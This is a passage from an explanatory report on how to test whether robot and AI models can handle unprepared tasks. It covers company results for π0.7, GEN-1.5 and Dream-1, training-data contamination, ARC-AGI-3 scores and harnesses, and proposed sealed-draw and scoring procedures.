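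For comparison, ten operators controlled the same arms remotely. They averaged 375 hours of experience across the company's robots, including plenty on the smaller one, but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms and had no chance to warm up. They succeeded 80.6% of the time and averaged 90.9% on a measure that gives credit for partial progress, compared with the model's 85.6% on that measure.

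This is close to the human comparison that a test with cushions would need, because the operators had the base skill but no practice in the new conditions. However, each operator made three attempts, so only a third of the 30 attempts were first tries. With so few attempts, a measured rate of about 80% is compatible with a true rate between roughly 63% and 90%, so the two rates could differ more than they appear to. No whole number of successes out of 30 gives exactly 80.6%, so the company may have calculated the figure differently. The operators also worked by remote control, and would presumably have folded the shirts well by hand.

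Operators of the small robot often tilt its gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. When the model controlled the larger arms, it instead gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited their shape better. It changed its method to reach a familiar goal, as a block stacker would have to do when building with cushions.

But the task was the same, and only the arms were new. The model had learned from many examples how a shirt behaves and what a folded one looks like. A cushion test would keep the arms and change the material. Gao and colleagues compared changes from different categories and found that good results on one kind of change don't guarantee good results on another.

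Physical Intelligence still listed π0.7 as its latest named model in October 2026. All the figures for it come from the company.

### Learning from one demonstration

In August 2026, another robotics company, Generalist, announced a model that can attempt a task after a single demonstration. The demonstration lasts between 3 and 12 seconds and records camera footage and the grippers' movements. This recording goes into the model's 30-second memory, and the robot then tries the task without further training. According to Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the robot succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The tasks included opening jars, handling zips and taking money out of a wallet.

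The company then fine-tuned the model on five minutes of data for each task, about 50 demonstrations, and the average rose to 83%. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's internal numbers in small steps. GEN-1.5 took ten steps, while earlier robot models could need tens of thousands to learn a task. After one step on a minute of data, it reached 66.5% on a task it had not trained on before.

The 59% is the figure that matters for the criterion. The 83% belongs with the Olympics results, even though the training was so brief.

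A demonstration also shows the method. Someone who watches a jar being opened learns that the lid has to turn, and then only has to work out how to turn this lid from this position. With sandbags, a few seconds of video could show that the bags should be half full and overlap, but not why. To find out how much the demonstration helped, a tester would compare results on the same tasks with and without it.

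Generalist says it did not design the training data around the ten tasks and never trained the model to learn from demonstrations, which makes special preparation less likely. But the data comes from homes, warehouses and factories, where people constantly open and close things, and the company chose its tests without regard to what the data contained. Some of the ten tasks may therefore have been quite familiar, and Generalist itself compares the brief training to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows".

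One of the company's measurements fits that description. Ten steps of fine-tuning changed the model's weights by less than 0.15%, which the company takes as a sign that the model was rearranging existing knowledge and had little new to learn. However, small changes to the weights can still have large effects.

### The banana and the dustpan

In its most interesting example, Generalist fine-tuned GEN-1.5 on five minutes of people using a brush to sweep a block into a bowl. It then gave the robot a banana, and the robot used it to sweep the block into the bowl. This is a modest change, since a banana is long enough to push things and the movement is much the same.

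When Generalist gave the robot a dustpan, the robot lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl. It achieved the same goal by a different method, which suited the dustpan and did not appear in the fine-tuning data. To check whether the model had learned this method earlier, Generalist searched the descriptions of about 1.9 million scenes from its training data, and reports that the nearest ones bore little resemblance to the task. A search of descriptions can miss examples, since a person may tip something out of a pan in a scene labelled only "cleaning the kitchen".

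In another example, the company put a sheet of paper over the bowl. The robot moved the paper aside before putting the block in, and sometimes put the paper back afterwards. The model had undergone just one step of fine-tuning, on data with no covered bowls.

The language models that struggled with the T-block did not show this kind of improvisation, although the two tests are hard to compare. A dustpan's shape suggests how to use it, and people use dustpans in much the same way everywhere, whereas nothing about a cube suggests turning it by 45 degrees. The dustpan example also comes from selected videos without a success rate, so it shows that the robot can do this but not how often.

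In Generalist's *The Robots Build Now, Too*, a person builds a small structure from three Lego bricks, and a robot looks at it and builds a copy. The company calculates that three bricks in four colours allow 99,840 possible structures. Colour accounts for a factor of 64, and without it there are 1,560. Even that number overstates how varied the tasks are, because a robot that can pick the right brick and press it on in the right place can build any of the structures by the same routine. Lego bricks also lock together, so balance is not much of a problem. The company says it did no engineering specific to the task, but we can't tell from this how much its model had practised with bricks.

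### Demonstrations without success rates

In October 2026, the start-up Dream Labs released Dream-1. The company says Dream-1 can control robots it has never encountered, on tasks nobody has shown it, in unfamiliar places. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) presents videos from the company and from outside testers in about a dozen places, including Singapore, Paris and San Francisco. The videos show robots stacking cubes into a tower, folding shirts, restocking a shelf with cans, putting an egg into an empty slot in a carton and placing an apple in a box.

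The outside testers make the videos more persuasive than ones filmed entirely in a company's own laboratory, because it would be difficult to rehearse for so many different rooms and robots. But Dream Labs describes some of the clips as picked. A video of a robot stacking cubes shows that it succeeded at least once. Being able to do a task, in the sense used here, requires reliable success, so one would also need to know how many attempts failed.

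It would be misleading to compare these systems by success rate alone, because they had such different tasks, preparation and help.

| Test | Training aimed at the task | Help during the test | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard block puzzles in simulation | None by the testers | Ready-made commands; up to three attempts with notes | At most 2 of 27 for the best agent | University researchers (Ghugare and colleagues) |
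| Robot Olympics | Fine-tuning, mostly on less than 9 hours of data per task | None reported | 52% | Company (Physical Intelligence) |
| Air fryer, π0.7 | None deliberate; related episodes in the data | None, then coaching | Unfinished alone; much better with coaching | Company (Physical Intelligence) |
| Shirt folding on new arms, π0.7 | Folding data from other robots only | Generated pictures of each step | 80% | Company (*π0.7*) |
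| Ten short tasks, GEN-1.5 | None deliberate | One demonstration | 59% | Company (Generalist) |
| The same ten tasks after fine-tuning | 5 minutes of data per task | None reported | 83% | Company (Generalist) |

The fine-tuned GEN-1.5 has the highest success rate, and the block puzzles have the lowest. This order reflects the choice of tasks and the amount of help the systems received at least as much as their abilities. Opening a jar takes a few seconds and has an obvious goal, while some of the block puzzles required some thought even from their designers.

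All the robot figures also come from the companies that built the robots. A company can choose its tasks, decide what counts as success and publish the results it likes best. Simulated benchmarks of unseen tasks, such as AGNOSTOS, avoid part of this problem because several teams can run the same test, but they don't test robots on real materials.

### Cushions, sandbags and fruit

None of the tasks in these reports involves building with cushions or sandbags, or filling a crate with fruit. The closest task to building with cushions is folding laundry, because cloth is soft and never lies quite the same way twice. But a folded shirt doesn't have to hold anything up, so folding teaches a robot little about how soft things behave under load. The closest tasks to packing fruit are placing an apple in a box and an egg in a carton. A single apple doesn't need to be placed precisely, and a carton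 has a slot for every egg, so neither task requires the robot to work out how round objects fit together.

Even so, the way these robots work suggests which parts of the new jobs would be easy for them. On most of its robots, π0.7 plans the next second of movement, carries out at most half of it, and then processes new camera images. If four cushions had sunk by 12 cm, a simple block stacker following a fixed plan would go wrong, but π0.7 would probably lower the fifth to where the pile actually was, without anyone having prepared it for foam.

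Slow changes would be harder to learn from. π0.7 can take in up to six earlier camera frames, spaced a second apart, and GEN-1.5 has 30 seconds of memory. A cushion pile can take a minute to start leaning, and a bruise may take hours to appear. By then, the model would have no record of the placement or squeeze that caused the problem. It could detect that the pile was leaning, but it would have trouble learning from the mistake unless somebody gave it a longer memory or kept notes for it. The language models in BuilderBench kept notes between attempts, but they often drew the wrong lesson and didn't test it.

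Sandbags would probably cause the most trouble, because the important steps aren't obvious from the materials. Leaving a bag half empty is simple to do but easy to overlook, much like turning the lower cube of the T-block. On the evidence so far, a robot with a coach or a demonstration might well lay a decent row of bags. One told only to build a wall that holds back water would more likely stack full bags in a narrow pile.

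Outsiders may soon be able to check such guesses. Dream Labs offers Dream-1 through a public online service, and Physical Intelligence opened a trial version of its own service in October 2026, with a waiting list. A university laboratory with a suitable robot could connect it to one of these models, put a pile of cushions in front of it, and count both failures and successes.

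## How can a tester make sure the system was not prepared?

Once a tester announces that a robot will have to build with cushions, its developers can start training it to do so, and this may not take long. Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of data for most of its Robot Olympics tasks, and Generalist used five minutes of data per task. Publishing cushions, sandbags and fruit as examples of adjacent tasks therefore makes them weaker tests. They still show what a good test would look like, but a tester who wants a task the robot was not prepared for would now do better to choose a different one.

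Even then, developers can prepare a system without knowing exactly what the task will be, and sometimes without meaning to.

### Four ways preparation gets in

Sometimes the test task is already in the training data. This is the plainest form of *contamination*, the presence of test tasks or close copies of them in the data a system learned from. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games for testing AI agents, gives an extreme example of how much a copy can help. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs it, wrote a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves people had made, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Contamination of robot data is usually less blatant, as with the air fryer episodes in π0.7's training data.

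The training data may also contain tasks very similar to the test. The foundation's older puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, show a few pairs of coloured grids and ask for the rule that turns one into the other. The model receives each grid as a table of numbers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, its prompt did not mention the benchmark or say which number stood for which colour. Gemini still wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches the puzzles' colour code, so it had probably trained on many of them.

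Such training can help even if the model has never seen the hidden test puzzles. A developer can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, train it on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. Almost any hidden puzzle will then resemble one the model has practised. The foundation believes this happened with both older benchmarks, intentionally or not. A robotics company could do the same by simulating piles of thousands of soft objects, even if none of them were cushions.

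Developers who know what kind of task is coming can also build in their own ideas about how to solve it. They often put these in a *harness*, the software that passes observations to a model, stores its notes and carries out its chosen actions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a harness that the foundation deliberately filled with as much human intelligence as it could. It scored 95.3% on the public games in April 2026, when the best models scored 0.5% on hidden games without such help.

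People can also do this by accident. In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, points out that developers who build agents for popular video games usually know the games already and unintentionally build their own insights into the agents. Chollet's developer-aware definition of generalization excludes this kind of help.

Finally, developers can learn from earlier rounds of a test, even if they never see the tasks. Suppose a team makes 20 versions of a robot, each of which succeeds half the time, and tries them all on the same ten hidden tasks. Any one version has a 5.5% chance of succeeding at eight or more. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

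1 − (1 − 0.055)²⁰ ≈ 0.68.

If the team keeps that version and reports its score, the robot looks much better than it is, even though nobody has cheated. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argues in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) that AI teams end up tuning their models to published test sets, at least indirectly.

A system can also learn from another system's attempts at the same tasks. The software company Agno reports that a small Gemini model scored 37.33 on ARC-AGI-3's public games without help, and 96.42 when it had notes from a GPT-5.6 agent that had already played them.

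### A criterion that names its tasks

On the forecasting website Metaculus, people predict when the first general AI system will arrive. To count, a system must, among other things, be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or an equivalent model, from instructions written for people. A single demonstration is enough. A developer could buy a hundred of these kits, record people assembling them and train a robot on the recordings.

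A second question, about "weakly general" AI, has four conditions: a conversation test, a set of puzzles about ambiguous pronouns, a school mathematics exam and a video game. The system has to learn the game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, in less than 100 hours of play. Critics noted that this condition doesn't rule out earlier training on very similar games, so a developer could do most of the training there and use the 100 hours to finish it. They also objected to the exam, because the question allows exam papers from about 2015 to 2020, which are very likely to be in training data taken from the web.

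The question requires a single unified system, which rules out joining separate programs, but a developer can still train one neural network on all four tasks. Defenders of the question reply that a system able to do four such different things would have to be fairly general, and that nobody seems to have trained one just to meet the conditions.

The defenders would have a better case if the list were long or secret. Developers can train for four named tasks, and a tester shouldn't have to assume that they haven't. The car condition would be much stronger if it required a construction kit that an independent person chose after the developers had finished the system.

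### Hiding or inventing the tasks

The simplest precaution is to keep the tasks secret. The Animal-AI Olympics of 2019 was an early competition that did this. Entrants trained agents in a simulated arena with the same kinds of objects as the tests, such as walls, ramps and food, but the organisers kept the tests hidden. The organisers based many of the tests on experiments with animals. Entrants could not rehearse a particular test, but they could practise with the objects and read about the experiments.

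Knowing the category of a task can be quite useful to people preparing a system for it. In 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation held a 30-day preview contest in which entrants could study three public games before their programs faced three hidden ones. The winning program, which scored 12.58%, learned to predict which actions would change the picture and tried as many of them as possible so that it might reach a solution by chance. The runner-up worked in much the same way. Although the entrants had not seen the hidden games, they had found a method that suited this sort of game.

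Secret tasks also become less secret as they are used. If a model runs on its developer's computers, the test sends the tasks to those computers. A laboratory that connected its robot to Dream-1's online service would send the company pictures of whatever the robot was building with. Outsiders also have to trust whoever keeps the tasks secret, because they can't check whether the tasks are fair.

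Keeping test tasks secret may make a large difference to scores. *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, in the Czech business newspaper Hospodářské noviny, reports that Chinese open models fell by tens of per cent overnight in a new version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular ranking of AI models, that has a large share of secret tasks. Their developers may have tuned them to the old tasks, but many of the new tasks are also deliberately ambiguous, which may explain the fall instead.

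Testers can stop developers from learning between rounds by using each task only once, but they then need a steady supply of new tasks. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tried out 414 candidate games on 486 people and kept 135 of the games. Physical tasks would also need new materials each time. Two robots tested a year apart would face different tasks, so the tester would have to measure how well people do on each task before comparing the robots.

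In the Turing-AGI Test, which Ng proposed in January 2026, a judge designs several days of work that a person could do remotely at a computer, and does not reveal it in advance. For example, the judge might train the system as a call-centre operator, then give it feedback as it takes calls. The system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Since the test can include training, it also measures learning, as Bransford and Schwartz recommended.

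A judge could do something similar with a robot and a van full of building materials. This would take days of the judge's time, and a skilled person would have to do the same work for comparison. The result would also depend heavily on the judge. Judges who have to think of a task quickly may choose a familiar one, such as call-centre work, which companies already train AI systems to do. A judge could also favour a task that is likely to give the result they expect, perhaps without noticing.

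Software can generate tasks much faster than judges can invent them. For example, it might produce a new building task every second by varying the size, weight and stiffness of simulated objects. But tasks from the same generator often share a solution, like the thousands of Lego structures that a robot can build with one routine. A developer who copies the generator can also train the system on any number of its tasks. And if the test uses a real robot, someone still has to obtain the objects.

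### Checking or changing the training data

A tester can look for the task in the training data instead of hiding it. If a search finds a close match, the tester knows the system had some relevant practice. If it finds nothing, the search may still have missed a match, as with Generalist's search of scene descriptions. Someone also has to decide how similar two tasks must be to count as a match. Companies can search their own data fairly easily, but outsiders usually can't search it at all.

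A system's behaviour sometimes reveals what it was trained on, as Gemini's colour code did. A robot that folded the empty end of its first sandbag underneath, unprompted, might have learned to do so from footage of flood defences. It might also have worked out that an open bag would spill, so this behaviour is weaker evidence than finding the footage in its training data.

Researchers could also remove a subject from the data before they train a model. For example, they could remove everything about complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, then give the model the problems that led people to develop the field and see whether it reinvents any of it. For robots, they could train two models on the same data, but remove sandbags from one set. If both models built equally good sandbag walls, seeing sandbags in training probably made little difference.

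Filtering sandbags or cushions out of the training data would be the most informative remedy for a large model, but also the most expensive, because the model would have to be trained again. The filter would have to catch pictures, videos and written instructions, and would probably miss some. Sandbags are rare enough for this to be feasible, but cushions appear in nearly every recording of a living room. Removing all those recordings would also remove much of what the model learns about homes, and a failure with cushions could then be due to that missing knowledge.

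### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, the best-documented recent case of giving AI agents unfamiliar interactive tasks, uses several of these remedies. It has 135 games, of which 25 are public. The foundation uses 55 of the hidden games to test models over the internet and keeps the other 55 for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different in kind.

Each game shows the agent a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The agent can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, but it receives no instructions and has to work out the goal. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that the games would depend on basic ideas such as objects, shapes and simple physics.

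To check that the games differed from each other, the designers tried to write one program that solved two of them. They considered the games too similar if this program was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This check is lenient because a program that solves both games must be at least as long as the shortest program for the harder one. If the separate programs are already as short as possible, the joint program can therefore never be more than 50% shorter. With the invented program lengths used earlier for blocks and cushions, a joint program would take 850 bits instead of 1,300, which is 35% shorter, so the two tasks would count as different. The check removes near-duplicates, but a model could still get better at the whole genre by practising similar games.

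Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its report that humans can solve 100% of the games means that each game was solved by some people, not by everyone who tried it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average tester's score on the public games at about 48%.

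The score rewards solving a level in few actions. If a typical successful first-time player needs *h* actions and the agent needs *a*, the agent's score for that level is

(*h*/*a*)²,

up to a cap slightly above the human standard. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as the person would earn only 1%. A score of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean that an agent solved 62.7% of the games. It could have solved every level with about 26% more actions than the human standard.

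At release in March 2026, the best AI score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation's revised paper in April gave the best score as 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Models had to stop after five times the human number of actions, so any level they completed earned about 4% or more. They scored low because they completed very few levels, not just because they were slow.

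Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released three months later, scored 7.8%, according to the blogger Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

| Model | Games | Standard harness | With the provider's memory features |
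|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Hidden | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hidden | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Hidden | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hidden | 62.7% | 99.9% |

### What the rise in scores means

Part of the dispute is about memory. With the Standard harness, a model can keep notes it writes for itself, but loses its private reasoning after every action. In July, OpenAI argued that this forced GPT-5.6 Sol to work out each game from scratch on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the model's score on the public games almost tripled.

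Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, accepted much of this argument. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that developers make for the benchmark but allows general settings that are open to all users. The Provider Adapter uses such settings, and the foundation now reports results from both harnesses.

The technology news site TNW was more sceptical about Astra's near-perfect score. Its article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result with the Standard harness. Many reports, including one of TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

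The harness greatly affects the score but can't explain all of it. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kinds of memory features in OpenAI's July test and reached only 38.3%, on easier games. Astra also scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol when both used the Standard harness. The adapter makes the comparison with people fairer in one respect, because people playing these games can remember what they were thinking a minute earlier.

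It is harder to tell whether the newer models had practised for this type of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the foundation had published the format, so the company could have trained it on similar puzzles. The foundation attributes the model's gain to better reasoning. But on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on the genre, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

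The same doubt applies to Astra, since OpenAI had studied the public games closely enough to publish an article about them five weeks before ARC Prize announced the result. There is also evidence that Astra worked things out during play. It invented a compact notation for the objects and rules of each game. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, which Kamradt, quoted on OpenAI's launch page, described as effectively reaching human parity. A model could have learned to take such notes by practising on similar games, but it would still have had to find the rules of each game it played.

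Astra is therefore good at learning new games of this type, and it had probably never seen the hidden ones. A tester cannot tell from Astra's scores whether it was unprepared in the strict sense. The foundation does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games, unlike much of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

### A sealed draw

For a physical test, the tester can prepare a large pool of tasks in secret and draw one only after the developers have finished the system. Even a large pool has to be secret, because developers who knew what was in it could prepare for every task. For 200 tasks, they would need 1,800 hours of data at nine hours per task, or about 17 hours at Generalist's five minutes per task. If they have to guess and happen to train for 20 of the 200, there is a 10% chance that the tester draws one of those.

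A sealed record stops the tester from swapping in a harder or easier task after seeing the robot, and stops the developers from claiming afterwards that this happened. The tester can make one with a *hash function*, a procedure that turns any text into a short code. Changing a single word changes the code completely, and nobody can work back from the code to the text. The tester publishes the codes at the start and reveals the texts later, so anyone can check that they match.

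The test could then run as follows:

1. **Write the pool.** Several people who have no connection with the developers each write tasks separately, aiming for about 200 task families. People who are good with blocks try the tasks, and the tester removes any that are too near to block stacking or too far from it.
2. **Fix the details.** Each entry states the materials, the exact instruction, the camera views, the commands and memory available to the robot, the time limit and what counts as success. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), which adapts ARC-AGI-3 and other benchmarks, treats even a changed description or a missing image as making a different test.
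3. **Seal the pool.** The tester adds a random string to each entry, so that nobody can identify a task by guessing its wording, and publishes a separate code for every entry. The tester can then open one entry without revealing the others.
4. **Freeze the system.** The developers hand over the robot and a fixed copy of its software, and publish a list of the task families they trained it for. If the model runs only on the company's computers, the tester has to rely on the company's word that it has not changed.
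5. **Draw the task.** A public lottery held after the freeze supplies the random numbers, by a rule that the tester published with the codes. If the task belongs to a family on the developers' list, or lies closer to one than a limit set in advance, the tester draws again.
6. **Open the entry and run the test.** The tester buys the materials, gives the robot the instruction exactly as written, and afterwards publishes the entry with its random string.
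7. **Search the data and retire the task.** The developers or an outside auditor search the training data for similar tasks, and the tester publishes what they find alongside the result. The tester then removes the task and its close relatives from the pool.

Developers could still train the robot to build with soft materials in general, and if they left that off their list, the tester might not find out. But they could not have aimed their training at the specific task, because when they handed over the robot, nobody knew which of the 200 tasks it would be given.

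## How should the attempt be run and scored?

If the tester draws the sandbag task, the robot's chances depend partly on the rules in the sealed entry, such as what the robot is told, whether it may practise and how long it has. Two laboratories with different rules could test the same robot with the same bags and report opposite results.

### The instruction

Hawkins (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, grades instructions by how much they leave to the system. He wrote about office and research work, but his three levels also fit sandbags:

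- **High agency:** "The river may flood tonight. Protect this doorway."
- **Medium agency:** "Build a sandbag wall across this channel that holds back water 30 cm deep for half an hour."
- **Low agency:** the medium instruction, plus advice to fill each bag halfway, fold the end under and make the base wide.

The medium instruction suits the criterion best because it gives the whole goal and leaves the method to the robot. The low-agency version specifies much of the method. With the high-agency version, a robot might sensibly shut the door, and the tester would learn nothing about its ability to build. Leaving out part of the goal is also unfair, because a robot told only to "build a wall" has done what the tester asked if it builds a neat, narrow one.

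### Practice and coaching

In a first attempt, the robot has never handled the materials. The tester can wipe a robot's memory to get many first attempts from it, but a person can make only one. Comparing 20 first attempts by one robot with human attempts therefore requires 20 people. The tester also has to check that no notes or recordings carry over between the robot's attempts.

Practice should come afterwards and be limited to a fixed number of attempts, such as ten. The robot should get the result of each attempt, including where the water came through. The rules should also specify whether developers may retrain the model between attempts.

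Robot models can rank very differently with and without practice. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, tested five models without training for the task and after training on 100 demonstrations of each task. On one type of arm, Physical Intelligence's earlier model π0.5 ranked last without this training and first with it, while G0.5 fell from second to last. The tasks and starting versions of the models also differed between the two tests, so the reversals can't be attributed to learning ability alone.

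Nobody should coach the robot during a first attempt. A tester who wants to know how much coaching helps can add a coached run at the end, using a script written in advance. Without a script, a coach can correct each mistake as it happens, and some coaches will do this better than others.

A person must still be able to stop a dangerous robot. When an evaluator stops a run for safety, Nguyen and colleagues count it as a failure with no credit for progress. They stopped testing one model after a single attempt at putting a cup in a drawer and scored the remaining 24 planned attempts as zero. This rule is reasonable for a safety problem, but readers need to know that the 0% success rate comes from one attempt.

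### What counts as success

In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe three of their team watching a robot pour ice into a sink. The robot emptied the cup, hesitated, then put the cup on the table and tipped it over. Two observers called this a failure and the third called it a success. The paper recommends writing detailed criteria beforehand and having someone who didn't write them do the scoring, which helps to expose ambiguous wording.

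Nguyen and colleagues do this with a card for each task. For example, a drawer has to be open by at least 70% of its full travel and stay that way for at least a second. Cushions, sandbags and fruit need much longer checks, because their failures can show late. The cards might look like this:

| Task | Materials | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Cushion wall | Twelve cushions, each 50 cm square and 15 cm thick | The wall is 1 m long and at least 50 cm high throughout, ten minutes after the robot lets go |
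| Sandbag wall | Sand, a scoop and small bags; a channel 60 cm wide | The wall holds back water 30 cm deep for 30 minutes and leaks no more than twice as fast as an experienced builder's wall |
| Fruit crate | Sixty ripe peaches, about 7.5 cm across; a crate measuring 40 by 30 by 20 cm | The crate holds at least 50 peaches, none above the rim, and an inspector finds no new bruises two days later |

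Each threshold should be hard to reach for a robot that treats the materials as blocks. Four layers of the half-kilogram cushions described earlier would be 60 cm high if the cushions were rigid, but they reach only 48 cm, so a robot that planned four layers and never measured the wall would fail. The crate would hold only 40 peaches in straight rows, but could hold about 59 if they were carefully nested.

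The depth of the water matters just as much. By the simple calculation used earlier, a wall one bag's length thick (about 36 cm) and as high as the water behind it tips over only when the water is more than about 79 cm deep. A robot could therefore pass a shallower test with a narrow wall.

Full-size sandbags are too heavy for many research robots, but smaller ones can pose the same problem. For each metre of wall, the water's turning effect and the wall's resistance to it both grow with the cube of the wall's size, so at one-third scale the narrow wall tips at a third of the depth, about 26 cm. At that scale, a bag weighs about 0.6 kg instead of 17 kg. Leakage doesn't scale the same way, because the grains of sand stay the same size, so the comparison on the card is with the leak from an experienced builder's wall.

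Some peaches may already have bruises that don't show yet. If 2% do, the chance that a batch of 50 has none is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so even a perfect packer would usually fail. The tester should keep the fruit for two days before the test and discard any that turn brown. Leaving some peaches unpacked would show how many bruises appear even when the robot doesn't handle the fruit.

A pass-or-fail score doesn't show which stages of a task a system can do. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a system that served a pancake in only 4 of 23 attempts but flipped it every time. They recommend scoring each stage with a list of yes-or-no questions. The answers also need checking. In the Toyota Research Institute study *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), people other than the original scorers rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs.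 The two sets of answers differed on success in 2.3% of cases and on individual questions in about 6%.

Partial credit can also reward skills the robot already had. When Nguyen and colleagues tested robots on closing a laptop, G0.5 earned 26% for progress without closing it once. It had started to lower the lid in all 25 attempts and got halfway in one. A robot could earn half marks for carrying sandbags to the channel and piling them neatly, even if the wall held back no water. It would be better to score the steps the robot knew from building with blocks, such as gripping and placing, separately from new ones, such as leaving bags half empty and widening the base.

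### When to stop

An attempt should end when the robot signals that it has finished, when time runs out or when someone has to stop it for safety. In one TRI experiment, robots turned a mug the right way up more often in reality than in simulation. The simulator stopped each run at a fixed time, but people let the real runs continue. When the team counted only the real robots' successes within the simulator's time limit, the success rate was about as low as in simulation.

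*ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) used a set of cheap robot arms and let the operator decide when to end an attempt, but an operator who expects a robot to fail may give up on it early. The tester can instead set a time limit in advance, based on how long people take to do the task with the same robot.

Sandbags would need a generous time limit. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers estimates that a levee 3 feet high takes 45 bags per foot of length. A wall a third of that height, built to the same plan with bags a third of the size, would take about 270 bags to cross a 60 cm channel. The robot that built with rice bags took 83 seconds per bag. At that rate, one wall would take more than six hours, and 20 walls would take about 125 hours.

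Checking a comparison repeatedly as results come in raises the risk of a false alarm. With five checks, each carrying a 5% risk, the overall risk is about 14%. Because these attempts are so expensive, a tester will be tempted to check early and stop once the results seem clear. Sequential tests are designed to account for such repeated checks. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, reports that one such test needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier procedures.

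Graded scores can reduce the number of trials further. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to graded scores, and the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives an example in which establishing a difference took 80 trials with pass-or-fail scoring but only 18 with a continuous score. For a sandbag wall, the score could be the depth of water at which the wall gives way.

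### Poor hands or poor understanding?

A robot may fail because its body can't do the task. Physical Intelligence did not attempt one of the Robot Olympics challenges, turning a dress shirt the right way out and hanging it up, because the robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve, a problem that a better model would not have solved. Bieger and colleagues make the same distinction more generally, between an agent's body and the controller that directs it.

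To test the robot's body separately, people can operate the same robot remotely, with only its camera views, the same gripper and the same time limit. Unlike the people in the human baseline, these operators should already know how to build a good sandbag wall, because this test checks whether the robot's body can build one at all. They should also practise stacking blocks remotely first, so that unfamiliar controls don't make the gripper look worse than it is.

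If the operators succeed, the tester can look for the cause of the robot's failure by swapping one job at a time:

| Who decides what to do | Who controls the arms | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person, remotely | The body, cameras or controls are not good enough |
| Person | Robot | The robot can't carry out the movements, even with instructions |
| Robot, in written steps | Person, remotely | The robot's plan is wrong |

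In the last arrangement, the operator has to follow the robot's plan exactly, even if it says to fill every bag to the top and the wall will leak as a result. This works only for a robot that can put its plan into words. Planning and physical skill also can't always be separated, since sensing when a cushion has stopped sinking requires both physical skill and some idea of why it matters.

*ArmnetBench v0.1* includes 600 recordings of people operating its robot arms remotely, alongside 2,518 runs by robot models. The recordings show that the arms can do the tasks, but they don't measure how often operators succeed, because they were made as demonstrations for training the models. In a test of unprepared robots, developers must not get the operators' recordings until the test is over.

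### Blind comparisons and shared test sites

An evaluator who knows which robot has practised stacking blocks and which has never practised with them may set out the materials more favourably for one of them. The TRI team hid from its evaluators which model they were testing. They ran every model in random order from the same starting arrangement before moving on to the next arrangement, and matched the objects to a reference picture on a screen.

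Small differences in the room can greatly affect a system's performance. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a system that folded a shirt in 13 of 20 attempts. After they reorganised the laboratory, it failed all eight attempts, although the shirt started in the same positions.

Other projects divide the testing among many sites. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) had evaluators at seven universities choose their own tasks and run two unidentified models on each, one after the other. The evaluators scored each model's progress from 0 to 100 and said which model they preferred. The ranking from these 612 comparisons was closer to the result of running every model on every task than the ranking from a conventional fixed set of tests was.

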